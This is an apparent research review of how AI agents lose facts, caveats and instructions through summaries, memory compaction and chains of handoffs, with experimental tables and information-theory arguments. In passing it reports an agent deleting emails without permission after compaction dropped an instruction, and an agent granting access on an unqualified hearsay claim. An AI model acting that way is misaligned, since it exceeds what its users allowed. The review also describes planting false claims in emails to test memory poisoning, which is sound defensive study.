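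A summary can also keep a claim and lose the reason to doubt it. In an example from *FACTWASH* (2026), an agent hears that someone said Alice had been promoted that morning. Its memory system leaves out that this was hearsay and records only that Alice became an administrator on August 3. A later step then gives her access she should not have.

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether the way a doubt is written affects how likely it is to survive summarization. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions with the same content. One version put the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A model compressed each version, together with seven unrelated notes, into a total of either 25 or 12 words. A second model then judged whether the result presented the claim as settled or doubtful.

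Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3 percent of the labelled versions and 14.4 percent of the bracketed ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 percent. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, preregistered a prediction and found almost the same difference with Haiku, 15.6 points. Making the bracketed version longer did not help. The labels worked less well when sources disagreed, because a single SOURCE line has no natural place for "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin".

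This seems to conflict with a result from *Facts Without Rules*, but the two experiments changed different things. Wang, Goyal and colleagues kept the limiting phrases the same and changed the label above them from "context" to "instructions", and survival changed by at most about 0.07 in either direction. A heading such as "instructions" only indicates how the summariser should treat a passage, whereas Kwon's labels separate the doubt from the claim and identify what kind of information it is. Kwon's budgets were also much tighter, and Kwon does not claim an effect at looser ones.

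### Facts stated in conversation

Working facts survive almost perfectly, but not everything else a user says does. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested memory systems, which store short records of past conversations for later use. A program generated facts about fictional users, and a model then wrote chats and emails containing those facts. Spencer could therefore compare each system's memory with a complete list of what it should contain.

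A system that extracted memories with a single model call recorded 74.6 percent of the facts correctly. A system that wrote memories and then curated them reached 84.5 percent and made about half as many errors, but used 4.6 times as many tokens. Typical errors were wrong dates, wrong reasons and statements credited to the wrong person. One system filed a user's permanent allergy under current health and later replaced it with a temporary cold.

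When a system had distorted or omitted a fact, the model using its memory got the related question wrong 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent when the fact was recorded correctly. Some facts may be harder both to store and to use, so the bad records may not have caused the whole difference.

Spencer also planted false claims in incoming emails. Two systems that stored memories as plain statements each repeated a planted claim as fact on 2 of 14 questions. A system that recorded who had made each claim never did so, and neither did a model that read the full messages. Spencer notes that 14 questions are too few to establish a difference between the designs, but the pattern fits the results for the 25-word notes, which often lost ownership phrases.

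Heavier compression also loses plain facts. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers had Claude summarize 2,000 facts about drugs to about one thirty-seventh of their original length, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and reported that the other 12 were gone. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent once read a file containing ten operational facts, including a rollback deadline, and researchers then deleted the file. The first summary contained none of the ten facts.

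### Unfinished coding tasks

A note about unfinished work has an advantage over a note about a conversation because the work itself is still available. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 real software problems. A second agent took over the files exactly as the first had left them, along with either nothing else, a written summary, a note with fixed fields, or the complete log of what the first agent had done. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of recorded actions and tool results.

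| Second agent | Files only | Files and summary | Files and full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4%, 99 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 52.5%, 41 events |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.5%, 49 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 49.2%, 21 events |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 34.3%, 175 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 49.2%, 73 events |

The summaries saved work, cutting the number of events by 30 to 46 percent. They had less effect on whether the agent solved the task, and the improvement over the files alone was statistically clear only for Devstral. Structured notes gave similar results.

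The table also shows *handoff loss*, the drop in performance when an agent starts from a note instead of the full history. With summaries instead of logs, Qwen solved 2 fewer of the 181 tasks, Gemma 9 fewer and Devstral 10 fewer. These losses are small given that the logs made the opening prompt about nine times as long. However, in 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already solved the problem and the second only had to avoid breaking the solution.

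The loss is small partly because a coding agent can recover some of what a note omits. It can read the changed files and rerun a failed test, and in this study it was instructed to check the note against them. But running a test can't recover an omitted detail such as "Alex told me this privately".

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports much larger losses from compaction. It uses only tasks that an agent had already solved with its full history. After compaction, agents solved 68.5 percent of them with the best method and 56.7 percent with the average method. This selection exaggerates the drop somewhat, because agents don't succeed on every attempt at the same task. Still, the differences between kinds of work agree with *Handoff Debt*. The four best methods all failed on the same 7.3 percent of coding tasks, compared with 15.2 percent of search tasks and 32 percent of a third group, called Workspace.

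The errors in *CompAct-Bench* often concerned the status of earlier work. Agents treated open questions as closed, reconsidered options they had already ruled out, or lost track of a resource they had found. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes one such case, in which a coding agent had decided how to do its task exactly as the user had asked. Compaction removed that decision, and the agent's behaviour changed. An agent can keep its plan, instructions and files through compaction but still lose a decision it had made.

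Compaction can also improve results. According to *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher with it on a data analysis test. GLM seemed to benefit mainly on tasks where its full history no longer fit in its context window. But with compaction, weaker agents got stuck in loops more often. Among agents that tended to stop too early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11 to 23 percent.

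### How reliable the counts are

*Handoff Debt* uses official software tests to decide whether an agent solved a task. Most of the other studies use a model to judge whether a summary contains an item, and these judgements vary in quality. Checking whether a summary still contains a particular instruction is fairly easy. In the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the judge model matched a person's labels on all 50 summaries that person labelled. Distinguishing a paraphrased limit from a weakened one is harder. In *Facts Without Rules*, the judge matched human labels on 92 of 100 items, but two of the paper's authors supplied those labels.

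Spencer had a second model, from a different company, regrade 8,985 answers. The two judges agreed on 87.9 percent, but the second was stricter, lowering scores by about 8 to 12 points. Comparisons between systems mostly came out the same, but the absolute percentages depend on the judge. Spencer has not yet compared the audit of stored facts, which gave the 74.6 and 84.5 percent figures, with human judgements.

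Kwon reports two mistakes that show how easily such experiments can mislead. When a stored memory contained two signs of doubt, the judge tended to reply in a format the scoring program could not read, so the program counted some of the clearest successes as failures. This more than doubled the apparent benefit of labels in an early version. Kwon's first set of ten claims, all about office work, then showed almost no benefit, while the later set of 60 showed a benefit of about 15 points on the same models.

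The material is also largely artificial. Wang, Goyal and colleagues wrote their own conversations, Spencer's users are fictional, and *Lost in Context Compaction* inserted most of its instructions. The two checks on outside material, the PrivacyLens records and the real software issues, both found heavy losses, so the researchers' own writing probably did not produce the effect. But these checks do not measure how often a working system loses a limit that matters. Measuring that would require records from real teams of agents and knowledge of what each user had meant to keep private.

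### What the dropped items have in common

These results suggest that summaries keep what the next step obviously needs. The facts that survived in *Facts Without Rules* were ones that the next agent could not do its task without. Summaries can drop facts as well as qualifications, as the lost drug facts and rollback deadline show. A note about a meeting looks incomplete without the time, but it still reads well without "not confirmed", so neither its writer nor its reader has a reason to look for the missing words.

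Many of the lost items also appeared only once, often far from the end of the record. The failed backup had most of these features. It was one line in a log, and each step in the planner's timetable, from closing the database to switching servers, could go ahead without it.

This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested a related idea, that models drop limits because they mistake them for background, by changing the label from "context" to "instructions", but the results did not support it. A direct test would keep the wording of a fact the same and vary only whether the next step needs it.

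The studies' results also differ on whether longer histories make things worse. In the tool-use histories of *Lost in Context Compaction*, the best summarisers kept about 90 percent of the instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer at 100,000. In *CompAct-Bench*, history length was almost unrelated to success within each kind of task. This may be because the studies measured different things. An agent can finish its task after forgetting an instruction about how to do it, so a benchmark that scores only finished tasks would miss many of the losses that *Lost in Context Compaction* counts. In the inbox experiment, for example, a test that checked only whether unwanted mail was gone would have missed that the agent deleted emails without permission.

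## How losses add up when summaries are written from summaries

Long jobs usually involve more than one handoff. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex compacts a conversation, it adds the request "Create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", according to the copy of the prompt in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). When the context window fills again, the model summarises a history that includes its own earlier summary, and it can no longer see what that summary left out.

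When agents write summaries from other agents' summaries, the share of facts they keep usually levels off well above zero but far below 100%. If losses simply multiplied, with each rewrite removing the same share of what the last one kept, almost nothing would remain after a few dozen handoffs.

### Eight lives in a world with hidden rules

Liu measured such chains in the November 2026 study of 56 artificial worlds, which calls one play of a world a *life*. The agent reads a text screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the next screen. The life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends play. Nobody tells the agent the goal, but a row of five marks shows its progress, and the highest mark it reaches is its score. In the world with the dials and lamps, one button starts a timed operation, and another completes it if the dials are set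 correctly and the agent has made one other move in between. The life also ends after three moves without a correct completion.

Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. A winning sequence of actions from one version reaches the goal in another at most 5 percent of the time. Because consecutive lives use different versions, a note helps its reader only if it contains something true of every version. The names in the worlds are invented, so the models cannot draw on anything they learned in training.

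Liu compared six conditions. The record of a life consists of its screens and actions, without the agent's reasoning.

| Condition | What the playing agent starts with | What the writer of the next note reads |
|---|---|---|
| Solo (*S*) | Nothing | No note |
| Relay (*R*) | A note of up to 300 characters | The previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay (*C*) | A note of up to 300 characters | The previous note and the record of every life so far |
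| Record relay (*F*) | The record of every earlier life | No note |
| Memory (*M*) | Its whole history, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note |
| Oracle (*O*) | The designer's statement of the rules | No note |

Relay is the ordinary handoff, in which eight agents play one life each. All four conditions with a sequence of lives used the same versions in the same order. Their scores are averages over lives 5 to 8, when the agents had had time to learn.

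| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of learning lost | Memory lives equal to eight Relay lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
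| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share of learning lost is (*M* − *R*) ÷ (*M* − *S*). For gpt-6.1-sol, a full history added 2.45 marks over playing with no information (*M* − *S*), and 0.64 of those marks (*M* − *R*), or 26 percent, were lost in the notes. In four of the six models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life. The chains learned more slowly than a single agent but were still improving at that point.

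A model that learns more does not necessarily pass on a larger share of what it learned. The model gpt-5.6-luna learned more from its own history than gpt-6-luna did, but it lost 48 percent of that learning in the chain, while gpt-6-luna lost 30 percent.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

In these terms, the handoff loss is *M* − *R*, which Liu splits as follows:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

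The term *M* − *F* is the loss from changing the agent, since it compares an agent that played the earlier lives with a fresh one that only reads their record. The loss from compressing once is *F* − *C*, the difference between reading the record and reading 300 characters written from it. The loss from compressing repeatedly is *C* − *R*. Agents in both conditions play from notes of the same length, but in Relay the writer has seen only the previous note and one life. The three terms add up to exactly *M* − *R* because *F* and *C* cancel.

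On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost the most, the scores were *M* = 4.24, *F* = 4.29, *C* = 3.47 and *R* = 1.65. The loss of 2.59 marks splits into −0.05 for changing the agent, 0.82 for compressing once and 1.82 for compressing repeatedly. The table gives the same split for all three models tested this way, each on its own ten worst worlds.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Repeated compression as share of loss |
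|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Letting the writer read the full record recovered 82 and 70 percent of the loss for the two strongest models without making the notes longer. It recovered only 40 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record. The figure for gpt-6-astra is negative because fresh agents with the record did somewhat better than the agent that had played every life. For the other two models, the loss from changing the agent could be zero.

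The ten worlds were chosen because their losses were large, which probably exaggerates these results. Some of them will have been among the worst partly because the Relay chains had bad luck there, so new runs would score better under any condition. On all 56 worlds, access to the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16. That recovers 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61 percent, a smaller effect than on the worst worlds.

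Nearly all the loss fell on worlds that take several lives to work out. On worlds that gpt-6.1-sol with memory could solve within two lives, its chains lost only 0.03 marks, compared with 0.62 on worlds that took three or four lives and 1.01 on those that took longer or that it never solved. Weaker models lost most on easier worlds and little on the worlds that were hardest for the strongest models, because they learned too little there to have much to pass on. A better model therefore mostly moves the loss to harder problems rather than removing it.

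### Why better instructions barely helped

Liu also tried asking for different notes. On its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 in Relay with the plain request for a note to the next player. It scored 1.98 when the writer was asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when the writer was asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Longer notes helped far more. With the plain request, the score was 2.48 at 600 characters and 3.83 at 1,500, but no higher at 3,000. When the writer had the full record, the score was 3.47 at 300 characters and no higher at 1,500.

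Suppose a different agent watches the database backup each night and leaves a short note for the next. Three times in two weeks, the job finishes in four seconds instead of an hour, each time after someone has cleared the server's temporary files. On any one of those nights, the agent sees a short run and a routine clean-up, has no particular reason to connect them, and writes that the backup finished without errors. Asking for a more thorough note wouldn't give the agent a reason to connect them, but a longer note might preserve the pattern because it has room to mention the clean-up. An agent with all 14 logs could see the pattern.

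Liu gives the same explanation. A rule that takes several lives to work out starts as scattered observations. The writer leaves them out because it doesn't know they matter, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. The record restores those observations, and a longer note keeps some of them.

One result fits this explanation less well. Liu asked writers of 1,500-character notes to mark what they had verified and record what they could not explain. This should have preserved the observations a successor needs, but the score was 3.49, slightly below the 3.83 for the plain request. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only ten worlds, or ordinary notes of that length may already include most such observations.

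### The arithmetic of repeated handoffs

Each world has a list of five to eight facts that together state its rules. To grade a note, a separate model read it and answered a multiple-choice question about each fact, with "the note does not say" as one option. Two such readers agreed on 91.1 percent of judgements.

In gpt-6.1-sol's chains, 89 percent of the facts stated correctly in one note were still correct in the next. The following calculation is an illustration and not part of Liu's paper. If 89 percent of facts survive each handoff and none return, the share left after seven handoffs, which is the number in a chain of eight notes, is

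0.89⁷ ≈ 0.44.

On this assumption, a complete first note would have lost more than half its facts by the eighth note. The real first notes contained only 30 percent of the facts, and the share rose to 50 percent by the fifth note and stayed there. On the same assumption, it would have fallen to about 13 percent by the eighth.

The calculation fails because facts do return. Each agent plays a life of its own and can discover something the inherited note lacked. About 14 percent of the facts absent from one note appeared in the next. If *x* is the share of facts in one note and *x*′ the share in the next, then

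*x*′ = 0.89*x* + 0.14(1 − *x*) = 0.75*x* + 0.14.

Starting from 30 percent, the second note contains 36.5 percent, the third 41.4, the fourth 45.0 and the fifth 47.8. The share stops changing when as many facts are lost as are added, which happens at

*x* = 0.14 ÷ (0.11 + 0.14) = 0.56.

In the calculation, each handoff closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 56 percent. The predicted 48 percent at the fifth note is close to the observed 50, but the prediction keeps rising, to 53 percent at the eighth note, whereas the real notes stopped improving.

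This two-state model treats a fact as either correctly stated or absent. Notes can also state a fact wrongly, and gpt-6.1-sol's chains repeated a wrong fact in the next note 60 percent of the time and corrected it 16 percent of the time. Wrong facts were rare, at about 6 percent in late notes, so they can't account for much of the difference. The model also gives every fact the same chances, which is a more important simplification. Agents soon find the easy facts, and those still missing later are mostly hard ones that return less often than 14 percent of the time. Late notes from the machine worlds, the group that includes the dials and lamps, contained 17 percent of the facts.

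The model also doesn't account for which facts are missing. A note with half the rules may let its reader make good progress, or it may lack the one rule that ends the life. In the database example, a high average over many facts would help little if the planner's instructions left out the failed backup.

Whether agents can relearn a lost fact matters as much as how well their notes preserve it. If they can't relearn it, any survival rate below 100 percent per summary means the fact will eventually disappear. Agents can rediscover how a button works by pressing it, but once a colleague's private remark has dropped out of the notes, no later agent can recover it from them. The second case is an instance of the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory.

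### Drifting towards what readers expect

The same formula appears in the theory of *iterated learning*, where each learner in a chain learns from what the previous one produced. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) begins with a choice between two languages. Let *a* be the chance that a learner taught by a speaker of language 2 ends up speaking language 1, and *b* the chance of the opposite change. In the long run, the probability that a learner speaks language 1 is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), whichever language the chain started with. If speaking language 1 stands for a note that contains a fact, then *a* = 0.14 and *b* = 0.11, which again gives 0.56.

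Their main theorem identifies the long-run level when learners reason by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Every learner starts with the same *prior*, a probability *p*(*h*) for each hypothesis *h* before seeing any data. The learner sees data *d*, updates, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities *p*(*h* | *d*), and produces new data from it for the next learner. Suppose that one generation's hypotheses already follow the prior. The data then appear with their ordinary probabilities *p*(*d*), and the chance that the next learner picks *h* is

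Σ *p*(*h* | *d*) *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*),

where the sum runs over all possible data. The next generation therefore follows the prior too. As long as learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other, a chain approaches this state from every starting point. The evidence that the first learner saw stops mattering.

For example, each agent in a long chain might expect backups to succeed on 95 percent of nights and learn about last night's backup only from the previous agent's slightly ambiguous message. Eventually, agents in about 95 percent of such chains would report a successful backup, even among chains that began on a night when the backup failed.

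How fast this happens depends on how much each learner passes on. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, analysed learners who estimate an average from *m* noisy examples. After *n* generations, the share of the original difference from the prior that remains is, on average, *c*ⁿ, with

*c* = 1 ÷ (1 + *σ*² ÷ (*mσ*₀²)).

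Here *σ*² is the variance of the examples and *σ*₀² the variance of the prior. If they are equal, a chain that passes on one example per generation keeps about 3 percent of the difference after five generations, while one that passes on ten keeps about 62 percent.

Griffiths and colleagues then tested the prediction on chains of people, each of whom learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The first person in each chain learned a downward-sloping line, though people tend to expect an upward slope. With four examples per person, all five chains had switched to an upward slope by the tenth generation. With 40 examples, only two of the five chains had switched by the eleventh. Liu's longer notes seem to help for a similar reason.

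The theory doesn't apply directly to Liu's chains. Language models are far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out. This may not matter much, since *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites work that found similar dynamics in learners that don't use Bayes' rule. A more serious difference is that Liu's agents also play the game. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) reports that learners no longer converge to the prior when they receive evidence from the world as well as from each other.

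Whether knowledge accumulates along a chain depends on what each learner passes on. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009), learners received some data from the world and some from the previous learner. When they could not tell the two apart, even long chains did no better than one person with data from the world alone. When each learner passed on how plausible every hypothesis was, knowledge accumulated. For ideal learners, this is equivalent to passing on all the evidence seen so far, so it is the closest theoretical counterpart to Liu's Record relay.

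Whalen and colleagues studied an intermediate case that is closer to an ordinary note. They asked 927 people online to sort eight blocks into two kinds. Each person saw a machine test two, four or six of the blocks and received the previous person's complete sorting, but not the reasons for it. Accuracy generally improved over the first few generations and then levelled off, often before the chain had reached the right rule. The facts in Liu's notes followed the same pattern.

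### Chains of people

Liu took the basic design from a study in which chains of people appeared to lose much less. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) describes ten chains of eight people playing ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game and then left a message for the next. The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. In most games, people who played alone with unlimited lives reached the same level as the chains after about the same number of lives, and the two groups' learning curves were closely correlated across games (*r* = 0.87).

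This doesn't show that people write better notes than models. The solo players came from an earlier experiment, and having unlimited lives may have made them more willing to explore. The human chains also had several advantages over Liu's:

- Each successor played the same levels again, so a message could pass on a route as well as a rule.
- The messages had no 300-character limit, and the typical one grew from two sentences to six over the eight generations.
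- Players earned a bonus that depended partly on how well the next person did.
- The message box already contained the inherited text, which players could edit, so keeping a sentence took no effort.

The editable message seems to have protected the chains from bad players. People who did badly changed less of the text, and a chain in which one player failed at the first level could recover completely in the next generation. Liu imitated this by asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the note it inherited, but its score rose only from 1.65 to 1.98. The human design may have worked mainly because its messages could grow, or because many of its games depended less on evidence from several lives. People haven't yet played Liu's worlds, although there is a graphical version they could use.

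### Chains that only retell

In another kind of chain, agents only retell a text, so a lost fact can return only if an agent guesses it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They measured general properties such as length and toxicity, not facts. Texts that started out different often moved towards similar values of these properties, which Perez and colleagues call *attractors*. They estimated an attractor's position from the fixed point of a straight line, like the line *x*′ = 0.75*x* + 0.14 above, whose fixed point is 0.56. The pull towards attractors was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and stronger when they could take inspiration from it or continue it.

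*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later study, tracked how content changed when small models translated texts out of English and back 100 times. Accuracy fell gradually, and faster through Thai than through French. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell on a passing car. By the tenth round through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined, and by the hundredth, that a small car had received compensation after hitting a rock. Stricter instructions and less random output reduced the loss of accuracy.

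Nobody had asked those models to shorten anything, so their errors were mostly distortions. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested something closer to a handoff between agents. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about library repairs and told it to share "the important parts" with the next agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 facts (34 percent) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at around 50 words.

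The rate of loss slowed along the chain. Falling to 34 percent in 20 steps means losing about 5 percent per step, and at that rate far less than one of the 26 facts would remain after 100 steps. Some facts were fragile and others almost permanent. Half of the hedges and attributed claims were gone after one step, while the name of the city survived in every chain. Once only about nine facts were left, each agent probably had little reason to cut further.

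The early losses in a chain resemble those from a single summary, but chains also change how certain a text sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and passed each through a chain of 100 steps. On a 0-to-10 scale of certainty, the versions began 4.81 points apart and ended within 0.60 points of each other, at around 4.4. Tentative passages became more confident and overconfident ones less so, so a reader of the final version could hardly tell how certain the original writer had been.

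### From artificial worlds to real work

The size of the loss probably differs on real tasks, and Liu doesn't claim otherwise. The summaries were limited to 300 characters, which is much shorter than what most agents write. The worlds also require knowledge that an agent rarely gains in one life, whereas much ordinary work consists of steps an agent can report as soon as it has taken them. In software work, the files also preserve part of what earlier agents learned, which helps explain the small losses KC and Budathoki found.

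Some real problems resemble Liu's worlds. Finding the cause of an intermittent fault, as in the backup example, means comparing observations from several sessions. Long investigations and experiments often require the same kind of comparison, and they are also the jobs most likely to outlast a single context window.

Access to the record may help less in such cases than it did in Liu's experiment. There, each life lasts at most 60 moves, so a writer can read seven or eight at once. A coding agent's record can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and summarisers already miss many instructions in a history of 100,000 tokens. Even with Liu's short records, compressing once lowered scores by between 0.72 and 0.92 marks on the worst worlds.

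Repeated rewriting can also fail suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its entire memory of useful lessons after each step while working on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the agent's 63.7 percent with no memory.

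Zhang and colleagues used this one case to motivate their own method, which adds and edits separate entries instead of rewriting everything. But the case illustrates a risk that an average survival rate does not show. If each rewriting had a 1 percent chance of such a collapse, about 45 percent of agents would have had at least one after 60 rewritings.

For real work, the most important comparison is between a summary written from the previous summary and one of the same length written from the record. KC and Budathoki's interrupted software problems would suit this test, but each involved only one handoff.

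## What a chain of agents can and cannot recover in theory

The data processing inequality explains why later agents cannot recover a private remark from notes that omit it. It also supports an argument that a single agent should do at least as well as any team with the same evidence. The argument for teams is that real models use long records badly. Whether to split a job therefore depends on whether the long record or the handoffs would hurt performance more.

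### The data processing inequality

Let *Y* be the right answer to some question, *H* the full record, and *M* a message that an agent writes from the record. *Mutual information*, written *I*(*Y*; *M*), measures how much an ideal reader's uncertainty about *Y* falls on reading *M*. It is zero if *M* has no bearing on *Y*. Since the writer produces *M* from *H* alone,

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *H*).

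The data processing inequality limits what a chain of agents can recover. A message written from a record carries no more information about the answer than the record does, and an agent that sees only the message can recover no more than the message carries. The same limit applies to every later rewriting, so a summary of a summary carries at most as much information about the answer as the first summary did.

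The inequality limits the evidence a reader has, but not how well the reader reasons about it. If the checker in the database example reports that the backup took four seconds instead of the usual hour, the planner can work out that it probably failed, even if the checker did not. But however well the planner reasons, it cannot infer from "The move is ready for tonight" that the backup took four seconds.

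The information that a message loses is

*I*(*Y*; *H* | *M*) = *I*(*Y*; *H*) − *I*(*Y*; *M*),

which is what the record would still add for someone who had read the message. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, show that this is exactly how much worse an ideal reader's predictions become, if the score for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. A message is *sufficient* in this sense when the loss is zero. This is stricter than the earlier definition of a sufficient text, which required only that the reader's decision stay the same. Here the reader's probabilities must stay the same too.

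For the database move, assume that the scripts and the disk are fine, so the move is safe exactly when last night's backup succeeded. Let *Y* be whether it is safe, and let backups succeed on 95 percent of nights. The checker's record includes the log, which settles *Y*. If the checker writes the same three sentences whatever the log shows, the planner learns nothing about *Y*, and the loss is

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20 nats,

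where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the report also gives the backup's outcome, the loss is zero.

A loss of 0.20 nats looks small because it is an average over all nights. The planner, which is 95 percent confident that the backup succeeded, loses only 0.05 nats on a night when it did, but 3.0 on a night when it failed. The harm from the planner's decisions can be just as uneven. Suppose postponing the move does 1 unit of harm and moving without a backup does 10. Without the log, the planner does best to go ahead every night, which does 0.5 units of harm on average. With the log, it would postpone only after failures, and the average would fall to 0.05.

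Losses add up along a chain. If one agent writes *M*₁ from the record and the next writes *M*₂ from *M*₁, then

*I*(*Y*; *H* | *M*₂) = *I*(*Y*; *H* | *M*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂).

Neither term can be negative, so a good second handoff cannot make up for a bad first one.

### Accurate reports that lose everything

A message can be accurate and still lose all the information that matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If the two types are equally likely and the order and delivery are independent, each agent correctly reports a 50 percent chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Together, the two reports lose all the information the agents had about whether the types match, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, nats. If the agents instead tell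 each other which connector type was ordered and which arrived, they lose none of that information.

Chu and Shen tested this with 60 combinations of orders and products. When agents reported only probabilities, the best way of combining them gave the right answer in 44 cases. A model that read the specifications got all 60 right. But in a different task, where three agents each had an independent sensor reading of the same machine, combining their reported probabilities recovered the exact probability every time.

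Collecting only a verdict and a confidence level from each subagent is therefore safe for some tasks but not all. The orchestrator loses the most information when the answer depends on how the subagents' facts fit together, because no subagent can judge that alone.

### Going back for evidence

The inequality applies only to a reader whose sole evidence is the message. A planner that also opens the backup log can learn more than the report contained. The agents in Liu's worlds regained lost facts by playing the game again. In the model of Ao and colleagues, a tool result or a database query counts as a new signal, but a second agent's rereading of the same report does not.

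Eight problems illustrate the difference. In each, an agent had to assign service providers to appointments, working from short reports. The first agent got five of the eight right. A reviewer that saw the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer that could request the full records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Every decision made by the reviewer without access to the full records was the best possible one given the reports, so more thinking would not have helped.

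A reader can also ask the writer for what it needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of repair decisions and another agent the error code to look up. When the first agent had to send entries without knowing the code, within a limit of 64 tokens, the second answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the first agent received the code before sending entries, the second answered all 100 correctly. This advantage disappeared when the first agent used a compact encoding that fitted the whole table into the limit. For a table of 64 yes-or-no entries, a writer that does not know the question needs about 64 bits to be sure of including the answer. If the reader asks first, the question takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1.

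If the reader can check some things for itself, the best message may be one that gives fewer correct answers at first. A result by Ao and colleagues can be illustrated with an office that has ten meeting rooms, each free or taken, and a projector in one of 1,024 lockers. An inspector can report only ten bits, enough to list which rooms are free or to identify the projector's locker, but not both. If people ask about rooms much more often, listing the free rooms gives the most correct immediate answers, but someone who needs the projector may have to check 1,023 lockers. If the inspector reports the locker instead, no request needs more than one check. A writer whose reader can look things up should therefore favour facts that are hard to find again.

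### The argument for a single agent

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the data processing inequality to argue against dividing work. An agent with the whole record could write the message itself and then do whatever the message's reader would have done, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the reader's. Ao and colleagues prove more generally that if messages never loop back, no arrangement of agents can beat an ideal decision-maker that has all the same evidence, including every tool result.

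Both proofs compare the team with a perfect reader. Tran and Kiela assume "perfect context utilization", meaning that the single agent uses a long record as well as a short one. *PACE* (2026) notes that their result also requires the single agent and the team to have the same total reasoning budget, and may not apply to tasks that need separate contexts or tools running in parallel.

Tran and Kiela then tested real models on questions that require several linked facts. They compared one agent with five kinds of team, using Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives average accuracy for one agent and two of the teams. In the sequential team, each agent does one step and passes a message on.

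| Budget (thinking tokens) | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

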